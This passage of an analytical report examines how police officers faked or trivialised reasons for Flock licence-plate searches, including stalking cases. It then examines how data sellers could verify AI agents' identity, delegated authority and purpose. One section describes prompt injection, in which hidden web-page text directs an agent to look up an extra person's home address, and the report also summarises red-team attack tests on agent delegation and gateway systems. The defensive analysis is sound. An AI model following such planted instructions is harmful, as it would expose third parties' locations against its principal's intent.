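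The Buford officers seem to have entered their real reason for searching, often just "RV" for residency verification. The school district defended the searches as a way to protect families who do live in the district. With a list of permissible purposes, somebody would have had to decide in advance whether to include school enrolment, although an entry as broad as the exception for government functions in the driver's privacy law would probably have covered it.

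Other officers treated the reason field as a formality. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026), another EFF investigation, found that on 7 May 2025 an officer in Goshen searched 82,413 cameras and gave the reason "idk" ("I don't know"). *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an officer in Oklahoma searched over 83,000 cameras and gave the reason "ghjhghjg". EFF found dozens of joke entries and thousands of meaningless ones such as "test". It contacted the police forces and learned that they had at most "counseled" a few of the officers.

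### Virginia's mandatory reasons

A Virginia law that took effect on 1 July 2025 requires police forces to report to the state police the specific purposes of their searches and the type of offence in any criminal investigation. In April 2026 the Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism published an analysis of 200,000 searches by nearly 150 Virginia agencies from July to October 2025. WVTF's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* reports the results.

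Officers entered reasons such as "suspect", "suspicious" or "suspicious vehicle" for more than 1,800 searches, under 1% of the total. That count excludes abbreviations such as "inv" and "CJ", which officers also often used. One deputy in Northampton County ran more than 500 of the "suspicious" searches, on over 100 plates. His sheriff agreed that the entries were too general but said the deputy had been working on drug cases. The sheriff's office audits searches every month and had never referred a deputy to internal affairs over them, so it apparently accepted hundreds of entries that the sheriff now considers inadequate.

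Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, thinks many of the searches may have broken the new law because the entries contain too little information to show that the searches complied. He blames the law for leaving enforcement to each police force and imposing no real consequences on individual officers. Brad Lehmann, a criminologist, suggests that officers may lack training or be taking shortcuts with paperwork. The analysis covers only the period after the law took effect, so earlier entries may have been worse.

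### What an entry cannot show

A vague entry doesn't mean the search was improper. On the day the Virginia law took effect, police in Norfolk made nearly 900 searches for a driver who had hit an officer while fleeing, and the reasons they entered included "123" and "NPD", the department's initials. In Davidson, North Carolina, an officer entered "Employment Background". The police chief told EFF that the search concerned a possible breach of a protective order, which had come up during a background check.

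A plausible entry in the reason field doesn't mean the search was proper. In Wisconsin, police officer Cristian Morales allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic and labelled the searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty. A Milwaukee officer, Ayala, allegedly entered "investigation" each time he looked up a former partner, even though there was no investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed*.

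About 20% of the 12 million searches in EFF's dataset used vague terms like "investigation" or "query". An officer could have run any of these searches for a murder inquiry or to follow his wife, and the forces that own the cameras can't tell which. The names in the log can also be misleading, because local officers have run searches for federal immigration agents and lent them logins. The logs also don't record how many officers decided against a search because they would have had to explain it, so they probably understate the benefit of asking for a reason.

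An AI agent would make the entries harder to judge. A reviewer can spot a careless officer's "idk" and look into that search, but a language model would write a fluent, specific entry whether or not anybody had a good reason for the search.

### Blocked words and fixed menus

In May 2025 an official in Johnson County, Texas, gave "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason for a search of 83,345 cameras across the country. The police described the case as a search for a missing person. Documents EFF later obtained showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a fetus and asked prosecutors about possible charges. Illinois forbids the use of its licence plate data in abortion cases. In June 2025 Flock began excluding Illinois cameras from any search whose stated reason contained a forbidden term.

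Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) extends this filter to all police customers who want it, and covers immigration enforcement as well as reproductive care. Flock says the filter helps forces obey differing state laws without extra training or paperwork. But according to the ACLU (2026), officers quickly found that typing "investigation" or even "hehehe" would get past it. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had negotiated a similar filter for his state, later called the agreement "meaningless" because officers could easily get around it.

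Flock also says it doesn't store or log the blocked queries. If an officer types "immigration", gets no results and tries again with "investigation", a supervisor can't see the first entry, which would be good evidence that the second was false.

In December 2025 Flock replaced the compulsory text box with a compulsory menu of offence types, adapted from the categories police use to report crimes to the FBI. Thomas (2025), writing for Flock in *Offense Type Dropdown*, says the menu makes records consistent and easier to audit without slowing officers down. Officers can still type a reason, but they only have to if their force requires it or they pick "Other".

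The ACLU objects that the menu only gives officers a list of acceptable answers, true or not. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports that joke entries continued into 2026 and that many officers select "other". The menu also includes minor offences. Cris van Pelt's *Disproportionate by Default* found that the Texas state police often chose "Traffic Infraction - Criminal Justice Purpose" and in several cases retrieved more than 250 days of a car's movements. Van Pelt campaigns against the cameras and runs Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes the logs, but anyone with the same logs can check his figures.

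Unlike free text, a menu prevents meaningless entries such as "ghjhghjg" and lets an auditor count how often each force searches for each offence. But it would also have hidden the Texas case, since an officer in the same position could pick a category and leave the text box empty. Flock's menu also initially did little to limit the data officers could retrieve, unlike the menus in commercial databases. In August 2026, Flock announced that forces would be able to choose which offences outsiders may search their cameras for, which will give officers a stronger motive to pick the wrong offence.

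### Redacted logs

Since October 2025, Flock has also let police forces leave the search reason and case number out of the logs they publish on their Flock web pages. Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse*, says officers often put sensitive details of active investigations in the reason field.

In December Flock emailed customers to say that the logs of other forces' searches would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched or the reasons they typed, "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety" (quoted in van Pelt, *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*). One police force mentioned names, plates and vehicle details but not reasons when it described the change (Have I Been Flocked, *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*), so Flock may not have removed the reasons everywhere.

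Flock had grounds for concern. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that some police forces had released logs without blacking out the plates, and that van Pelt's site had collected more than 2.3 million of them. Van Pelt himself describes a Houston entry that contained a person's name, birth date and criminal history. He thinks Flock could have limited the length of the text box instead. That would stop officers from pasting in whole reports, but they could still enter a name and birth date.

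Publication also made officers less candid. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a police intelligence centre near Houston told officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons. The ACLU had expected this, because the Texas search would have attracted no attention if the officer had left out the word "abortion".

### Who caught the stalkers

The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing licence plate readers, and soon confirmed more than a dozen other cases. In 26 of the original cases, the alleged targets were the officers' wives, girlfriends, former partners, former partners' new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet.

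Marci Bakely, who lives in Georgia, could not understand how her former boyfriend, a police chief named Michael Steffman, always knew where she had been. He eventually told her that he had looked her up on Flock only once. She then found records on Have I Been Flocked showing that he had searched for her plate and her teenage daughter's about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

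Outsiders uncovered other cases in the same way. One of the Milwaukee officer's alleged victims found her plate on the site. In Joplin, Missouri, readers of the logs spotted a pattern that police had missed in 14 months of oversight, according to van Pelt's *Sunlight for the Surveillers*. A reporter noticed unusual searches by a Florida sergeant, whom prosecutors have since charged, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

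These men were exposed by their repeated searches for the same plate, and the reasons they entered did little to help. The reason field mostly exposed officers who wrote down what they were doing, such as those in Buford and Texas. Flock's menu makes officers less likely to do that, and its redactions remove the names and plates that someone reading another force's log would need to spot a false reason. An officer's own force can still find him, but in Bakely's case the officer was the chief.

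Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that the arrests show logging works. Flock also has software, Audit Assistance, that flags suspicious patterns, and in July 2026 the company said that police in Albany, Georgia, had fired five officers after such alerts. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95% of them or 5%. Van Pelt estimates that a force that shares its cameras nationally would have to review about 150,000 searches a week, which is too many for people to check without software.

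Even prompt detection comes too late for some victims. In September 2026, police in San Jose, California, said that an officer had searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was. The force fired him. Lartey reports in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (2026) that prosecutors did not charge him, partly because California's law on unauthorised searches doesn't cover licence plate data.

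### Case numbers

Flock has offered police forces a case number requirement as an option since July 2025, and will make it mandatory for every search by the end of 2026. Officers may omit the number in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) also promises to make Audit Assistance compulsory and to suspend users who behave abnormally. He told the Post that he had hoped local lawmakers would impose such rules, but they had not.

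A case number is harder to fake than a reason because it refers to a file that somebody else can open. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that case numbers could "make lying harder and detection easier" in a well-managed police force. But the ACLU also warns that officers can enter a false number, and that the public can't tell what a number refers to without requesting the file. Langley didn't promise in the announcement that the software would check whether the case exists or involves the car in question. Without that check, an officer could search for his ex-wife's car using the case number of an unrelated burglary.

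EFF and the Institute for Justice want police to get a warrant instead, so that a judge considers the reason before the search. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, objects that officers usually need plate information quickly and that getting a warrant could delay their response to a threat.

In September 2026, Missouri's governor ordered officers to state a "legitimate purpose" and police forces to audit searches monthly. Forces must also delete records within 30 days unless they are needed for an active investigation. Like the Virginia law, the order relies on what officers type. Wyoming legislators are considering a bill that would make police delete a record within three minutes unless the plate is relevant to an active investigation or a violation of the law. That would leave almost no records for an officer with a false reason to search.

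## Verifying who an AI agent is and whom it acts for

Flock's search logs sometimes name an officer who had lent his login to the person who ran the search. Similarly, if the investigator in the earlier example gives his AI agent his own password, a data seller's log will name him for searches the agent ran.

To avoid this, a data seller needs to know which software is calling, which person or organisation (the principal) it acts for, and what authority the principal gave it. A seller can be right about one of these facts and wrong about the others. US Info Search, for example, knew that Court Ventures was sending it queries, but not that Ngo was behind some of them.

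### Which software is calling

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes an agent's model, configuration and running program from the authority delegated to it.

A data seller learns very little from knowing which model an agent runs on, because a landlord's agent, an investigator's agent and a stalker's agent may all run on the same one. An agent's configuration, meaning its standing instructions, tools and credentials, could distinguish the landlord's agent from the investigator's, but the operator can change it at any time.

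The running program is the easiest to verify. SPIFFE, a framework used by companies such as Uber and Netflix, checks a program's properties and gives it a short-lived certificate. One agent may run as thousands of programs at once, and each can have its own certificate. The certificate proves that a trusted program is making the request, but not what the program will do next. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends tying each agent's short-lived identity to the signatures of its code and model, and rechecking that identity at every critical operation.

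Knowing which software ran a search would help a data seller mostly after something goes wrong. The seller could block a faulty agent without closing the investigator's account, and an auditor could tell the agent's searches from the investigator's.

Few organisations yet set up AI agents so that their identity can be verified. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% treat agents as separate users with their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are long passwords for software, and the rest let them use a person's login. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) explains that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials, the logs record the person as the user.

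### From a paper licence to a signed one

The investigator's agent is looking for the woman's address so that he can serve her with court papers. Before the database's operator handles the agent's request, it needs proof that the agent is acting for a licensed investigator.

Suppose the state licensing board issues verifiable credentials, which are digital documents that software can check without a phone call. In this model the board is the issuer, the investigator is the holder, and the database is the verifier. The board looks up the investigator's licence and writes a file with his name, licence number and expiry date. It signs the file with a private key, a number that only the board has. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the board signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

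The file also contains the investigator's public key, and the matching private key stays on his phone. When he opens an account, the database sends him a random number, which his phone signs. A thief who copied the file could not sign the number without the private key, whereas a scan of a driving licence has no such protection.

The database doesn't have to contact the licensing board each time, but it does have to decide whether to trust the board. Epic alleges in its lawsuit that the people behind sham clinics invented provider numbers and websites. Anyone who did that could as easily have invented a licensing board to issue their credentials, and its signatures would have been mathematically valid. Somebody therefore has to keep a list of genuine licensing boards and their public keys.

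### The agent's own credential

The investigator could now lend his agent the phone or the password, which would bring back the original confusion. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls sharing credentials a bad idea "in all contexts". It recommends giving an agent its own identity and credentials, bound to the user who operates it.

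The usual way to do this is OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar. The investigator logs in to the database's authorisation server himself, and the server shows him what the agent is requesting permission to do. If he approves, the server gives the agent an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The agent never sees his password, and he can revoke its access without changing the password.

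A token can name the person who gave permission, the software acting for that person and the service that should accept the token. It can also list the permitted actions and set an expiry time. With these details it works as a delegation credential, a signed record of the principal, the agent and the limits on what the agent may do. The investigator's token might permit one search of this database, for this woman's current address, within the next hour.

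Ordinary OAuth tokens are rarely so precise. They describe permissions with short labels called scopes, and a scope such as "people search" would let the agent look up anybody. At one search a second, it could look up 3,600 people in an hour. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed permissions, which could include the woman's name and the single field the agent may retrieve.

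Most tokens also work for whoever holds them. The August post recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession, an addition to OAuth that ties a token to a private key. The agent signs each request with that key, so a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it.

### What the database checks

The database can run a series of checks on the agent's request before it searches, and each check stops a different kind of false request.

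| Check | What it would stop |
|---|---|
| The board signed the licence credential, and the investigator holds its private key | A forged or copied licence |
| The board has not revoked the licence | An investigator who has lost his licence |
| The investigator approved this agent, and the agent holds its own private key | A stranger's agent using his name, or a thief with his token |
| The token is for this database and has not expired | Somebody reusing the token with another seller, or the next day |
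| The request falls within the token's scope | A search on the woman's brother |

The third check would have mattered most in the SelfRx case, because whoever sent the requests would have needed the company's private key to use its name. It would not have stopped GuardDog or Marquis Hooper, because both used their own names.

Revocation takes more work than the other checks because the facts can change after the issuer signs. The board can publish a list of revoked licences for the database to consult. Designers mostly give the agent's token a short lifetime, so that a stolen or unwanted token soon stops working. The token can still remain valid for minutes or hours, and an agent acts fast enough that it may do harm within an hour.

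Revocation also applies only to future requests. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that a second agent may keep working after the first has changed its plan, and that a saved copy of the data remains after access to its source is lost. If the investigator withdraws his agent's permission ten minutes after the search, the agent still has the woman's address. The paper describes VERA, a system that tracks who delegated to whom, so that revoking a delegation cuts off the agents that depended on it unless somebody else has independently authorised them.

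### Authority along a chain of agents

The investigator's agent might pass the search to another company's specialist agent, which then calls the database. The database needs to verify that the specialist has permission from the investigator's agent, and that the investigator's agent was entitled to give it.

The safe rule is that each agent may pass on some or all of its own authority, but never more. Engineers call this attenuation. If the investigator allows his agent to search for one woman and to send emails, the agent may let the specialist search for her but not send emails. It can't let the specialist search for her brother, because it has no authority to do that itself.

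Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well for one step of delegation but poorly for longer chains. Only the authorisation server can narrow a token, so an agent has to go back to the server each time it needs to pass on less access. Prakash (2026) adds in *AIP* that the new token has no record of the chain that led to it. This is slightly too strong, because OAuth's token exchange extension has an optional field for listing the agents involved, but a database can't count on companies filling it in.

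Sunil Prakash, of the Indian School of Business, designed the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) to solve this problem. Its token gains a block each time one agent delegates work to another. In his example, a person's system signs an opening block that permits searching and email, with a budget of $5, a 30-minute limit and at most three further delegations. A coordinating agent then adds a block that gives a specialist agent only the search permission and $1 of the budget. It records the reason as "research query: climate policy trends" and signs the block with its own key. The specialist sends the whole token to the search tool, which checks every signature and confirms that no block grants more than the one before it. When the work is finished, the specialist may add a last block that records the result and the cost.

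Prakash implemented the protocol in two programming languages and measured how much time its checks add. The faster version verified a simple token in 0.049 milliseconds and a token with five delegations in under one millisecond. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds, which is less than a thousandth. He ran everything on one computer. Over a real network, the database would also have to fetch the signers' public keys at least once, which takes longer than checking the signatures. Even so, slowing customers down would be a weak reason for a data seller to refuse to check signatures.

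He also tested the system with 600 attacks, 100 each of six kinds, such as using an expired token or altering a valid one. It rejected all of them. A comparison system without signatures rejected none, and one with ordinary signed tokens rejected two-thirds. The results show that the software correctly enforces six rules, but they don't show how the protocol would fare against other kinds of attack.

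The ordinary tokens failed to stop two attacks, a delegation beyond the permitted number of steps and a delegation with a blank reason. Prakash's protocol requires a reason at every step, so it rejected the blank ones. But it checks only that the field isn't empty, so it would have accepted the "ghjhghjg" that an Oklahoma officer typed into Flock.

The default settings would also be too loose for people searches. Prakash recommends a simple profile with four limits: which tools the agent may use, how much it may spend, how many times it may delegate, and when the token expires. None of these restricts whom the agent may look up. The protocol's advanced settings allow finer conditions, but these are harder to write, and badly written or malicious rules can slow down the computer that evaluates them.

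The start of the chain is another weakness. AIP identifies a long-lived agent by a web address, and a signature proves that the signer controls that address. A fraudster could register an address for a few dollars and produce a valid chain in which a nonexistent detective agency authorises its agent to find the woman. For a people search, the first block would have to come from someone who had presented a licence credential or passed the seller's own vetting.

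### Standards in late 2026

Most AI agents that call outside tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to databases and other services. MCP uses OAuth for authorisation. A tool's server must check that the token it receives is meant for that server, and it may not forward the token to another service. This stops a poorly built server from using a customer's permission with another service.

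The rules are optional, though. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that covered about 2,000 MCP servers and found authentication on none of them. Some of those servers may not have needed it, since a tool that reports the weather has nothing to protect, but a people-search tool does need a login. Zhou and Zhang add that MCP standardises only coarse scopes, so a database operator who wanted to limit an agent to one woman's address would have to define that scope.

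NIST has started work on the subject but has not yet published instructions that a data seller could follow. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It consists mostly of questions, some of which a permissible-purpose rule would also have to answer. The paper asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey the intent of its actions, and how to tie each action back to a human's authorisation. It also asks whether a user who may see several pieces of data separately may see what an agent makes by combining them, which is close to the objection to data brokers' profiles.

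The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a description of a 10 November conference talk (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

| Date in 2026 | What NIST published |
|---|---|
| August | The post on credential sharing and other bad habits, which drew on the responses |
| September | Final guidelines on protecting login and access tokens from misuse |
| October | A second post, on design principles for managing agents' identities |
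| By November | A summary of the responses, on an online resource hub |

The final September guidelines (NIST, 2026) are the closest to something a company can apply now. They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). They are not specifically about agents, but an agent's token needs the same care. The October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), belongs to the same series as the August one. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. SI stands for "super intelligence", the centre's new name for AI. The centre plans to build a demonstration with commercial products and write a practical guide based on it.

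Respondents to a separate NIST request, about the security of AI agents in general, gave similar advice. Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that companies including Okta and Twilio wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities, limited permissions and very fast revocation. Respondents broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells identity software, but the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that writes login standards, gave the same advice. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents wanted the government to offer guidance and promote standards.

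NIST's current work mostly doesn't cover the investigator's case. The concept paper covers mainly agents that a company runs within its own systems, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Almost every customer's agent is external to a data seller. The August post acknowledges that agents acting for consumers are harder, because a business has little control over them and may not be able to tell an agent from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on replacements for passwords, is in the early stages of exploring ways to bind an agent's credential to its user.

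In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that government agencies had no unified system for establishing the identities of their own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

A seller that wanted to start today could combine OAuth tokens that name the agent and the investigator, proof of possession, and its own vetting of customers. It would have to design the rest itself, and its version probably wouldn't work with anyone else's. Prakash counts four draft standards for agent identity that appeared in early 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. One of them had the placeholder "TODO Security" instead of an authorisation section.

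### Right agent, wrong search

An agent can pass every check in the database's table and still do something its principal never wanted. The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that somebody has planted in text it reads. Suppose the investigator's agent opens a web page about the woman's old employer, and hidden text on the page tells it to look up the manager's home address too. The agent's identity is genuine and its token is valid, so signatures alone would not stop the search.

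Zhou and Zhang suggest separating the information an agent may use from the sources that can give it permission. The agent can learn from a web page that the woman has changed her surname and use that in its search, but the page can't authorise a search on anyone else. Something other than the model has to enforce this separation, because the model receives the investigator's instructions and the web page as one stream of text. A token that names the woman would do this, since the database would refuse the search for the manager whatever the agent concluded.

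SpruceID (2026), which makes verifiable-credential software, compares prompt injection to holding a photograph up to a face scanner. It argues in its comments to NIST that limits on an agent's permissions contain the damage when an injection succeeds. The company sells such limits, but its argument holds for an agent that tries to exceed them. The limits are less useful when the misuse falls within the agent's permissions. For example, planted text could tell the agent to find the woman's address, as the investigator asked, and then post it publicly, but the database would receive only the permitted search.

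Someone also has to choose the agent's limits. The investigator may not know in advance which records his agent will need, and few people will write a precise permission for each task. Some systems have a language model pick the scope by comparing the task with a list of possible permissions. This is convenient, but the limit is then only as reliable as the model's choice. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter design, SUDP, in which the agent never holds the credential. A separate custodian keeps it, checks that the user approved an exact description of the operation, and carries out only that operation.

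Asking the investigator to approve every search would keep him in control only if he read the requests. The August post warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start clicking "allow" without thinking. Criminals already exploit this habit by sending login requests to a victim's phone until he accepts one. The investigator might notice a request to search for someone he has never heard of if it were the only one, but probably not if it were the fortieth that day.

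Some agents also avoid these checks without breaking any rule. An agent that operates a web browser clicks through the same pages as a person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) notes that such an agent bypasses the controls on requests between programs. A seller that wanted delegation credentials from every agent would have to detect those using its ordinary website, or require a fresh signature from the customer's phone for each sensitive search on that site.

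A private key can be stolen or lent like any other login, though a key locked inside a phone is harder to copy than a password. An investigator can still hand over the phone, or run a search for a client who is a stalker, as the investigator hired by Rebecca Schaeffer's killer did. A credential would identify the investigator afterwards, but whether the investigator's reason was acceptable is a separate test.

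### A record of everyone who asks

Identity checks create data about the people being checked. If every agent presents a credential that names its principal, each data seller builds up a record of who looked for whom, and when. An investigator's searches might reveal which company his client is about to sue. A woman who looks up her stalker's address to see how far away he now lives would leave her own details, and a record that she fears him, with a business she has no reason to trust.

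When a task passes through a chain of agents, the completed AIP token shows who authorised the task and every agent that handled it. Auditors want this record, but it also lets the last company in the chain learn about all the others, perhaps including the law firm that hired the investigator.

The objection is strongest if identity checks spread beyond restricted databases. South and colleagues argue that keeping the web open will require reliable ways to authenticate agents. But authentication could have the opposite effect if websites began to demand it for ordinary reading. A person whose agent checks a bus timetable shouldn't have to say who she is. The argument for requiring identification is that the data can cause harm, which is a reason to limit the requirement to sources such as licensed address databases.

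For those databases, verifiable credentials can reduce what the seller learns. The technique is called selective disclosure, and the mobile driving licences that some states issue use it to let a shop confirm that a customer is over 21 without seeing her birth date. The investigator's credential could work in the same way:

1. The licensing board takes each field of his licence, such as his name, his licence number and the words "licensed private investigator", and adds a different random number to each.
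2. It turns each pair into a hash, the kind of scrambled string that California's deletion platform uses, and signs the list of hashes.
3. The investigator's phone stores the original fields and random numbers. When the database asks for proof, the phone sends the signed list, the words "licensed private investigator", and the random number that goes with them.
4. The database hashes those two items and finds the result in the signed list. It now knows that the board vouched for the statement, and the other hashes tell it nothing.

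The random numbers are essential. Without them, the seller could hash every name on the board's public register until one matched.

Hiding the investigator's name doesn't make him anonymous, because the signed list is the same each time he uses it. Two sellers could compare their records and find that they have the same customer. The board can prevent this by issuing him a batch of single-use credentials, and some newer kinds of signature produce a different proof every time. His agent also needs to vary its keys, because an agent that signs with one key everywhere identifies him almost as well as his name would. AIP allows disposable keys, though they are meant for short-lived assistants rather than for privacy. In a state with few investigators, a seller may still be able to guess who he is from the words "licensed investigator" and a search in a small town.

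US law requires users of credit reports to identify themselves and resellers of motor vehicle data to keep records of who receives it. A seller of either kind of data could accept a credential without a home address or birth date, but it would still need a name or something that can be traced to one.

People who are looked up have privacy interests too, which often conflict with those of the person asking. Marci Bakely learned what her former boyfriend had done because she could read search logs. A woman who asks a consumer reporting agency who obtained her report should get a name, because she couldn't tell from "a licensed investigator" whether to be afraid. Letting requesters stay anonymous would also make it harder for sellers to warn one another about applicants they had refused, such as Ngo.

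A compromise is to give each investigator a separate pseudonym at each seller and have a third party, such as the licensing board, keep the key that connects the pseudonyms to his name. The seller could still count his searches and suspend him if he ran thousands of them. A court, a regulator or the person he searched for could ask the board to reveal who he was. The seller would hold less information for criminals to steal, and an employee browsing the logs would not learn which investigator was working on which case.

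This moves the risk to the board, which would hold the names behind every pseudonym. The arrangement depends on the board revealing a name when it should, and the board might be slow to answer a frightened woman. If the seller's log lists her as the person searched for, she could at least learn that somebody had looked her up. The board would then have to decide whether her fear justified naming the searcher, and it would need rules for deciding within hours, because a stalker with her address could reach her soon.

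## Checking purpose when an agent calls a tool

After a database verifies an investigator's licence and his agent's credential, it still has to check whether a particular search fits the reason he has access. Commercial lookup databases mostly leave this to the user, who picks a purpose from a menu. A newer idea for AI agents is to infer the purpose from the user's request and compare each tool call with it.

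### From a request to a certificate

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes such a system, which places a server-side program called a gateway between the agent and its tools. For example, the investigator might tell his agent to find the woman's current address so he can serve her with court papers.

1. The gateway takes the request only from the investigator's own authenticated message, so a web page or attachment can't add to it.
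2. A classifier, which may be a set of rules or a language model, sorts the request into classes such as read, summarise, update, delete and export. It also extracts limits, such as which records the user named.
3. The gateway writes the classes and limits into a certificate with an expiry time. The certificate works only for that user, that software and that account key.
4. The gateway hides every tool the request doesn't call for. This agent would see the address search but not the bulk download.
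5. When the agent proposes a search, the gateway compares the tool, its arguments and its likely effect with the certificate. It can run the search, refuse it, ask the user to clarify, or hold it for a person to approve.

A search on the woman's brother would fail at the last step, even if the investigator's account allows the search. Longer tasks need several certificates. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate covers only the search. The gateway issues a second one for the deletion once the user has chosen a record.

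A certificate can only remove permissions, even if somebody has tricked the classifier. If the account allows a set of tools *S* and the certificate allows a set *C*, the agent can use only the tools in both sets, *S* ∩ *C*. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate has to be at least as narrow as the request and the gateway has to predict correctly what each call will do.

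The system also doesn't check whether users should get the information they request. A stalker who typed "find my ex-wife's new address" would get an accurate certificate for reading that one address. The certificate only keeps the agent within the user's request, so deciding whether to allow the request requires a separate check.

### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested the whole system with three open-weight models, running each model three times on 34 invented tasks. Of the 306 trials, 198 involved an attack, a mismatch or an ambiguous request, and 108 were ordinary tasks.

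| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Improper action completed | 0 of 198 |
| Improper action accepted as a draft for a person to review | 40 of 198 |
| Ordinary task completed without review | 0 of 108 |
| Ordinary task that produced a draft for a person to review | 36 of 108 |

The zero in the first row is weak evidence of the certificates' effect, because the researchers didn't run the same models without them. The underlying software already turns risky changes into drafts. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, it completed no improper actions even without certificates.

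The models did poorly on the ordinary tasks, mostly because they sent malformed tool calls. All three (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next-80B) were well behind the best models available by late 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

Certificate errors matter more for people searches. In another test, the same models identified the broad class of a request 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact records it covered only 18% to 58% of the time. Nearly every people search is in the same class, "read", so only the exact limits separate a search on the woman from a search on her brother. When the researchers rescored the trials under strict rules about limits, improper drafts fell from 40 to none, but useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. They wrote the rules after seeing the failures, so the rules may work less well on new tasks.

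A people-search database could avoid much of this difficulty by having the user enter the person's name, birth date and case number in a form. Ordinary code could then set the limits from those fields, so no model would have to extract them from a sentence.

Drafts would also protect the woman less than they protect a company's records, because someone can approve a drafted payment before it is made, but the agent has her address as soon as it reads it. The gateway would have to hold a request for a home address for review before releasing anything, as it does with a bulk export.

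### Checks based on the user's own wishes

Two other designs control what agents do with personal data by following the wishes of the agent's user.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which of their own details it could pass to tools such as a travel booking service. The team then built a model that predicts a person's next decision from their earlier ones and from those of people who made similar choices. The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests it was most confident about, but it would have allowed 15.2% of the requests that the person would have refused.

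In a people search, the permission that matters is that of the woman being searched for, and she has usually never had the chance to make decisions a model could learn from. Even if she had, a model that grants about one in seven of the requests she would refuse makes far too many errors to be trusted with her address. A model like this could safely refuse requests on her behalf, but it should ask her before granting any.

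*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rule that an agent may use data only for the task its user set, unless the user explicitly allows more. In one of its eight prototypes, a patient asks an assistant about a blood pressure reading. When no preferences are set, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a set of training data and a drug advertiser. When preferences are set, the conversation goes to none of the three, and the patient gets the same answer.

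This resembles European purpose limitation, except that the user's task defines the purpose. That improves on letting companies write their own purposes, but in a people search the user is the person asking. The investigator's preferences would protect his conversation with the agent, but not the woman whose address he wants.

### Registered purposes in the EU identity wallet

The European Union is about to require organisations to declare their purposes before they request data from its digital identity wallet, a phone app in which people will keep documents such as identity cards and driving licences. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) requires an organisation that wants data from wallets to join a public national register. The organisation must describe each intended use, list the data it plans to request for that use, and disclose any intermediary that acts for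 it. Officials check these details against official records and must reject an application they can't verify.

Each organisation then gets a certificate that proves its identity to the wallet. The 2025 rules also let countries issue a second certificate that lists the uses and data the organisation registered. If a shop that registered for age checks asks for a home address, the wallet can warn the user that the shop is asking for more than it registered. Officials may suspend an organisation that asks for too much. Within 24 hours, they must tell it why and how to appeal.

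The Commission amended these rules in July 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1730* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces the Commission's reasons, says that the second certificate should follow automatically soon after registration, so that wallets can check requests against the registered use. A companion amendment delays the rule on validating these certificates until August 2028.

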